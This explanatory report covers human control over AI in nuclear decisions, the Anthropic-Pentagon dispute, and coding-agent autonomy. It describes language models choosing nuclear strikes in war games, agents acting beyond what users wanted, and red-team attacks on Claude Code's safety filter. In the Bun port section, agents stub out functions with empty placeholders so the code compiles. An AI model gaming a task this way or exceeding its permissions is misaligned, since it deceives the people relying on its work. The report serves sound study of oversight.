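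When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

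The understanding doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify compliance. Verification would be hard even if both governments wanted it. Satellites that can count missile silos can't reveal what software runs in a command bunker. A government could change its code the day after an inspection, and neither is likely to show its main rival how its nuclear command system works. Each therefore has to rely on the other's self-interest, which offers some assurance because a government that let software launch its missiles could be destroyed because of a bug.

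Xi and President Trump have since agreed to further measures, though none are specific to nuclear weapons. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", apparently a regular one, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

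Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation. But the requirement is weaker than the Lima statement's, which is for human *control* of the decision. An officer who merely passed on an AI system's order might count as "involved". Bessent also described the scope inconsistently, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

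### US law and policy

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. Officers check that the order is genuine, and launch crews carry it out. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

A later president can replace a posture review, so Congress has tried to put the principle into law. The defence law for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The provision only states policy and sets no penalty. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey proposed a stricter bill in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, but Congress didn't pass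 it. The ban in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would also be stricter if it became law.

### Why governments draw the line here

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. A commander who bombs the wrong building also does permanent damage, but can stop before the next strike. A mistaken nuclear attack could bring retaliation within the hour, leaving no time to learn from the mistake.

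Warning time is short too. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. Once officers have detected a launch, assessed it and reached the president, the president may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

Militaries usually have reason to automate when warning is short, as with the defensive weapons that the Pentagon exempts from senior review. But a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so it loses much less by waiting for a person to decide.

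One argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that an enemy may doubt that a president would retaliate and kill millions of people, but wouldn't have the same doubt about a machine. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. But people would also be unable to stop such a machine from responding to a false alarm.

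On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. He reported a false alarm, though he could not prove it was one. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

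Petrov used his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the system lacked, to catch an error that the system had missed. Keating notes that people sometimes credit him with saving the world, though that may be too strong, since other people would still have had to decide to launch.

Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good warning system will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that a system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years on average. Over 1,000 years, we would expect one real attack and 100 false alarms, so about 99% of the alarms would be false. If engineers cut the false alarms by 90%, ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. A machine that launched missiles at every alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake before it responded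 to a real attack.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have given language models the authority to launch nuclear weapons in simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put eight AI agents in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All eight agents in a run used the same model. The study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model was run ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

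GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the scenario. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7% of its actions, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Even the low rates meant real use of the weapons in the runs, because the agents took hundreds of actions. GPT-3.5's 0.21% in the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone, amounts to an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per run. All five models escalated early in that scenario.

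Those models are now several generations old. Payne tested three newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in a game between the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

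In 95% of the games, at least one player reached tactical nuclear use (smaller strikes, typically on military forces) or a higher level. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
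| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often models used the weapons, because it counts every action at or above a certain level, and some of the higher levels are threats. Claude, for instance, described its own strategic threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases involved GPT-5.2. Payne attributes those two to a feature of the game that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. He describes the same two moves as choices in some footnotes, but explicitly states in the main text that they were not. GPT-5.2's own choices, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, were already extreme.

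Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Neither study had people play under the same rules, so neither shows whether human leaders would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which gave models and 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They were also poor at representing different kinds of people, since describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the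 models did. This study has the most useful design of the three, but it tested models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. Two of its researchers also worked on the study by Rivera and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent.

### How much the simulations prove

These figures don't measure the probability that an AI system would start a nuclear war, because victory in Payne's game depends on territory and not on lives. The player who takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a player who gets far enough ahead wins outright. A model that is about to lose on the final turn gains nothing by holding back, so a nuclear strike with a one in ten chance of working is the better move, whereas a real president would also have to consider the deaths it would cause.

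The prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which appeared in Claude's stated reasons for pressing its advantage. The game also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so Gemini's madman behavior in that role partly followed the prompt. Payne answers that every model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently from each other when given the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the prompts don't explain everything, but it doesn't show what the models would do under rules that punished escalation.

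Models may also act differently in a game than they would in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but the countries had names like Red and Purple, which hinted that the scenario was invented. They describe their results as an illustrative proof of concept and warn that different prompts could have made the agents more or less aggressive. No state has announced that it will give a language model this role, and Payne says that nobody proposes it.

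Even so, the model's behaviour was hard to predict. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and 21 games is a small sample. But a real nuclear alert leaves only minutes to decide, so it is worrying that a model might behave differently under a deadline.

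The other models didn't predict the change. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack on what turned out to be the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Rivera and colleagues also found sudden changes in the older models, whose escalation scores sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn for no reason the researchers could have anticipated.

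### The software around the decision

Petrov worked in early warning and had no authority to launch anything, so a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use would not have required a human in his job. A government could let AI interpret the satellite data, write the assessment and rank the possible responses, and still say truthfully that the president decides. With a few minutes to choose, the president might have little information except what the software had produced.

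Keating makes this point with the false report about a Chinese ship. Rivera and colleagues likewise warn that leaders may rely on an AI adviser so heavily that they carry out its proposals with minimal thought, in effect leaving the decisions to the AI. Payne expects AI to be used for target selection, assessments of escalation and crisis communication. For those jobs, the failed predictions in the simulations matter more than the nuclear strikes, because an adviser is meant to predict what an enemy will do next.

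There is still a decent case for using AI in early warning. Better software might not mistake sunlight on clouds for a missile launch, and faster analysis would give leaders more time to think. But fewer false alarms would also make people more likely to believe the remaining ones. In the illustration above, officers with the improved system would see a false alarm about once a century. Most of them would never have seen one, so they would probably find an alarm very convincing, even though ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

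AI could also hide the evidence a sceptical officer needs. Petrov knew that the satellites showed missiles and the radar did not. If software combined both sources into a single verdict of "attack, high confidence", an officer might never learn that the readings conflicted. Keeping at least one sensor's data separate and showing it directly to the officer would let them notice such a conflict.

The 2022 posture review comes closest to addressing this, because it promises a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision as well as executing it. But an analyst approving an AI-written assessment might be enough to meet that promise. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement doesn't mention early warning or intelligence.

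## Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons

Governments set their own limits on nuclear launch. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US military to a limit the company had set, and the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The dispute covered both exclusions, but only the weapons exclusion limits how far the military may let AI act alone.

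### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the exclusions on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. By fully autonomous weapons he means ones that choose and attack their targets by themselves, with humans "out of the loop entirely". His main objection is that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that supplying them would endanger American troops and civilians. He adds that the weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet.

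Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, so his objections to them are not ones of principle. He also writes that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He calls surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better software would not resolve.

Anthropic probably had concerns about weapons beyond their reliability. In a January essay that the court quotes, Amodei wanted "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". More reliable weapons would not ease that worry, since they would serve a dictator better.

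Anthropic accepted a great deal of military work. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and he calls partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. The Pentagon's directive counts weapons supervised by an operator as autonomous. It is unclear whether Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons includes them, because it covers weapons that take humans "entirely" out of the loop, and a supervising operator is still involved.

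Amodei's statement gives no test results to support the claim about reliability. In emails to the Pentagon, he said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. This explanation is believable, given how sharply a deadline changed one model's behaviour in Payne's nuclear simulations, but outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for it.

### The Pentagon's case

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which would prevent suppliers from forbidding any legal use.

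The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mostly about who should decide how Claude may be used.

The Pentagon objected to terms that would constrain it "beyond what is in the law". Directive 3000.09 already governs autonomous weapons, and if Claude is as unreliable as Amodei believes, it should fail the tests the directive requires. Unlike Anthropic's unelected executives, the officials who judge the results answer to an elected president.

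A military also needs to know that its tools will work. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it provides critical AI but keeps control over lawful uses. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department similarly wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

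Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave two examples of the veto he feared. One was a meeting in December 2025 where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander under attack might have to wait for the company's answer. This is the Pentagon's best example, although the call would have been needed only for a use the contract already excluded.

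The second example is weaker. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir, a contractor, about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reports that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic denied raising concerns outside routine technical discussions, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Nobody has identified anything Anthropic did to interfere.

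The appeal to existing rules is also weak because the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, can waive its senior reviews and is under orders to revise it. A requirement that use be "lawful" therefore leaves the department free to set many of its own limits. Outside limits are most useful when the department is loosening its own. But a company can also loosen its terms, perhaps to win a contract, and voters can't remove its managers.

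### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

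Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He made it formal on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

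Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The cases then went in different directions:

1. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction. It suspended Trump's order, the ban on contractors and the designation under the first law.
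2. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war. MeriTalk describes the combined effect: Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies.
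3. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the first designation.
4. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Lin's ruling undermined the Pentagon's main factual claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The government then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Lin found no real basis for expecting this and concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. The first law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term is nothing like sabotage.

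The second law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old one forever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, replied that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

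The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, but they conflict over the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Michael's email supports Lin's view that officials did not really fear sabotage. It is also consistent with the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract term mattered most, since a deal would have settled the dispute over that term.

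In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

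Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, so even if Anthropic won completely, the military would not have to accept the company's limits.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its statement, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* (2026), lists three "red lines". The military may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

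OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety and oversight protocols, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI relies partly on technical limits, running its models only in the cloud and not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. It also runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect particular kinds of use), which it says lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

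Critics doubt that the contract forbids much. In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 points out that the contract's language on weapons refers to Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons. On this reading, a weapon that passed the directive's tests would comply with the contract. OpenAI answers that the contract, existing law, cloud-only deployment, its safety software and the involvement of its own staff together prevent its models from powering autonomous weapons.

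Amodei was harsher in an internal memo that leaked to the press, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He is a competitor who had just lost the customer. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

The critics' reading of the clause seems right, but the technical limits do provide some protection. Cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone can't consult a model in the cloud if an enemy has jammed its link, but it doesn't rule out drones with a working link. The classifiers would have to block the rest. If OpenAI can use them to block something that the Pentagon considers lawful, it has more of an operational veto than Anthropic ever had. Otherwise, the red line on weapons depends mainly on the Pentagon's own policy.

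### What a contract term can do

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and it can set usage limits based on that knowledge as a condition of sale. Anthropic's refusal also drew public attention to a question that the Pentagon would otherwise have settled in private. But the limit applied only to Claude. The Pentagon had already arranged to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The military lost time and a capable model, but Anthropic's refusal did not stop anyone from building an autonomous weapon with a different model.

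Anthropic also had almost no way to check whether the military was respecting the limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the usage policy as purely contractual. Claude's national security version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The company would probably learn of a violation only from an insider, a contractor or the press. Asking a contractor how the military had used Claude was one of the few checks it had, and the Pentagon cited such a question as a reason to distrust the company.

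Even if Anthropic discovered a violation, it could not switch off the model, though it could sue or withhold the next version. The limit resembled the written safety rules at PocketOS in this respect.

The limit did not cover decision support. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines. A model could help put a school on a target list without breaking the contract, as long as people made the decision to attack.

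Anthropic could have asked for more, such as a requirement that someone check each target against recent images. That would have addressed the likely cause of the Minab strike better than a ban on autonomous weapons, but it would have involved the company much more deeply in military operations. Congress could impose the same requirement without giving any supplier a veto, and it would apply whichever model the military used. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's defence bill would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could use those records to see why a weapon selected a target, which Anthropic's contract never allowed the company to do.

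## Coding agents and the decline of step-by-step approval

Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, but it can study how programmers use Claude Code, its coding agent. Programmers were the first large group to work with agents every day, and many have stopped approving each step the agent takes.

A coding agent works in a loop. Suppose a programmer reports that an online shop charges sales tax twice. The agent searches the project's files for the code that calculates tax, reads it, changes a line and runs the shop's tests, small programs that check whether the software gives the right results. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises the change and tries again. Along the way it may install software or contact other computers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked for approval before every file change and every command. The company's *Auto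 mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away.

### How developers limited agents in 2025

Companies were cautious with agents of all kinds in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, first released in December 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams about systems in use or on trial. They found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 86 of the 306 had a system in use or on trial, and 60 of those answered the question about steps, so the 68% is about 41 systems.

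The teams said they limited the number of steps because agents made more mistakes on complex problems, planned the same task differently each time, and took longer when they took more steps. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepared insurance approvals, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous automatic checks. Other teams gave agents read-only access or hid the live system behind a restricted interface.

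Coding agents had an advantage because their developers could check the work quickly by compiling the code and running tests. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance work might become apparent only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval.

The survey is now old for this field. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, when the teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. They also recruited many respondents through their own professional networks. They recommend reading the results as evidence of how developers think about deployment, not as fixed rates.

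### How long people let Claude Code work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured autonomy by timing each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. That length then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

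Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving actions (being "in the loop") to monitoring them (being "on the loop").

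That is plausible, but a rising interruption rate is weak evidence that people were catching dangerous actions, given why they interrupted. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used Claude to classify decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

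### Could the models handle more autonomy?

Anthropic's February study claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence:

- The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that people were giving existing models more freedom.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
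- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate.

The METR comparison is the weakest. Its five-hour figure measures how long a person would need, and the model might finish much sooner, so a 45-minute turn doesn't show that anyone is holding it back. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. A 50% success rate is also acceptable only if someone notices the failures and can undo them. The staff figures show that people intervened less as the agent improved, but not that they had intervened too much before.

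By contrast, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think the ten-step limits in the production survey reflect real gaps in ability. They gave models 150 customer service tasks at a simulated computer shop, and in December 2025 even the best model failed about 40% of them. When one customer asked for a graphics card and gave the name that should be on the account, GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name.

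Both claims can be true, but of different kinds of work. Most Claude Code sessions involve software, where a failed test often reveals a mistake, but a wrongly changed account name might go unnoticed for months. Ritchie and colleagues tested models that are now about a year old, so the 40% is out of date, but their point that the safe amount of autonomy depends on the task still applies.

### Approval fatigue and auto mode

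Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93% of requests when the company introduced auto mode, an alternative to manual approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August 2026. These rates could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic tested how people respond to harmful ones.

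A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do a coding job in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, which is good evidence of approval fatigue. But the testers had no data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a company's database.

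Some users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Auto mode is meant to be safer than that without asking people to approve every command. It handles actions in three ways:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because programmers can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps a history of changes.
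3. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a filter. A model makes a quick decision about each one and reasons more carefully about anything it flags.

The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get a risky action approved. If the filter blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

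Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode. The first three in the table date from its introduction, and the others come from the August article. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to find the filter's weaknesses.

| Test | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | Allowed a harmful action | 17% |
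| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed a harmful action | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic improved the filter | Allowed a harmful action | 7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Allowed a harmful action | 11% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, but they are the most realistic because an agent really attempted those actions while trying to help someone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

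Auto mode did far better than the testers. It allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Also requiring the testers' approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few requests a day might add more protection, because they would have less reason to approve them without reading.

Even a good filter lets some harm through if an agent works for long enough. If an agent attempts ten dangerous commands over several months, and each has an independent 11% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%.

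Results from real use also favour auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so differences between the users and their tasks could explain some of the gap.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation, which seems fair because Anthropic sells the product it paid to have tested.

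On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What developers check instead

Developers who stop approving commands may still supervise the agent in other ways. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command because it describes the result the developer cares about.

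For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent as it worked. This fits poorly with Anthropic's description of experienced users as active monitors. One explanation is that the developers gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch.

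To review results quickly, the developers often assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also skimmed the agent's summaries. They tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, decided that the code "looked legit", and released it, despite not having known the programming language a month earlier.

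These shortcuts can fail. An agent may change its plan after someone has approved it, as the one at PocketOS did, and code can pass tests that aren't thorough enough to catch its errors. But the developers took more care when more was at stake. One approved every line of code in serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other companies may supervise agents differently.

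### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun gets over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves memory management largely to programmers, whose mistakes had caused leaks and crashes in Bun, and Rust prevents many of those mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate the 535,496 lines by hand. Claude's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He had early access to the model, Claude Fable 5.

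The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest of the 1,448 files. Two other copies checked each piece of work, seeing the code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.
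4. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

Sumner supervised the agents by correcting their process instead of their code. Two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to disrupt one another by setting aside or discarding unfinished changes, so Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, which met the literal request but left the software unable to work. Sumner changed the instructions again. Some of Bun's tests could overload the machine. Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" for these tests and had the operating system cap their memory and processing power, but the machine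 still crashed several times.

The port added about a million lines. Reading them all at an assumed 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but relied mostly on other checks.

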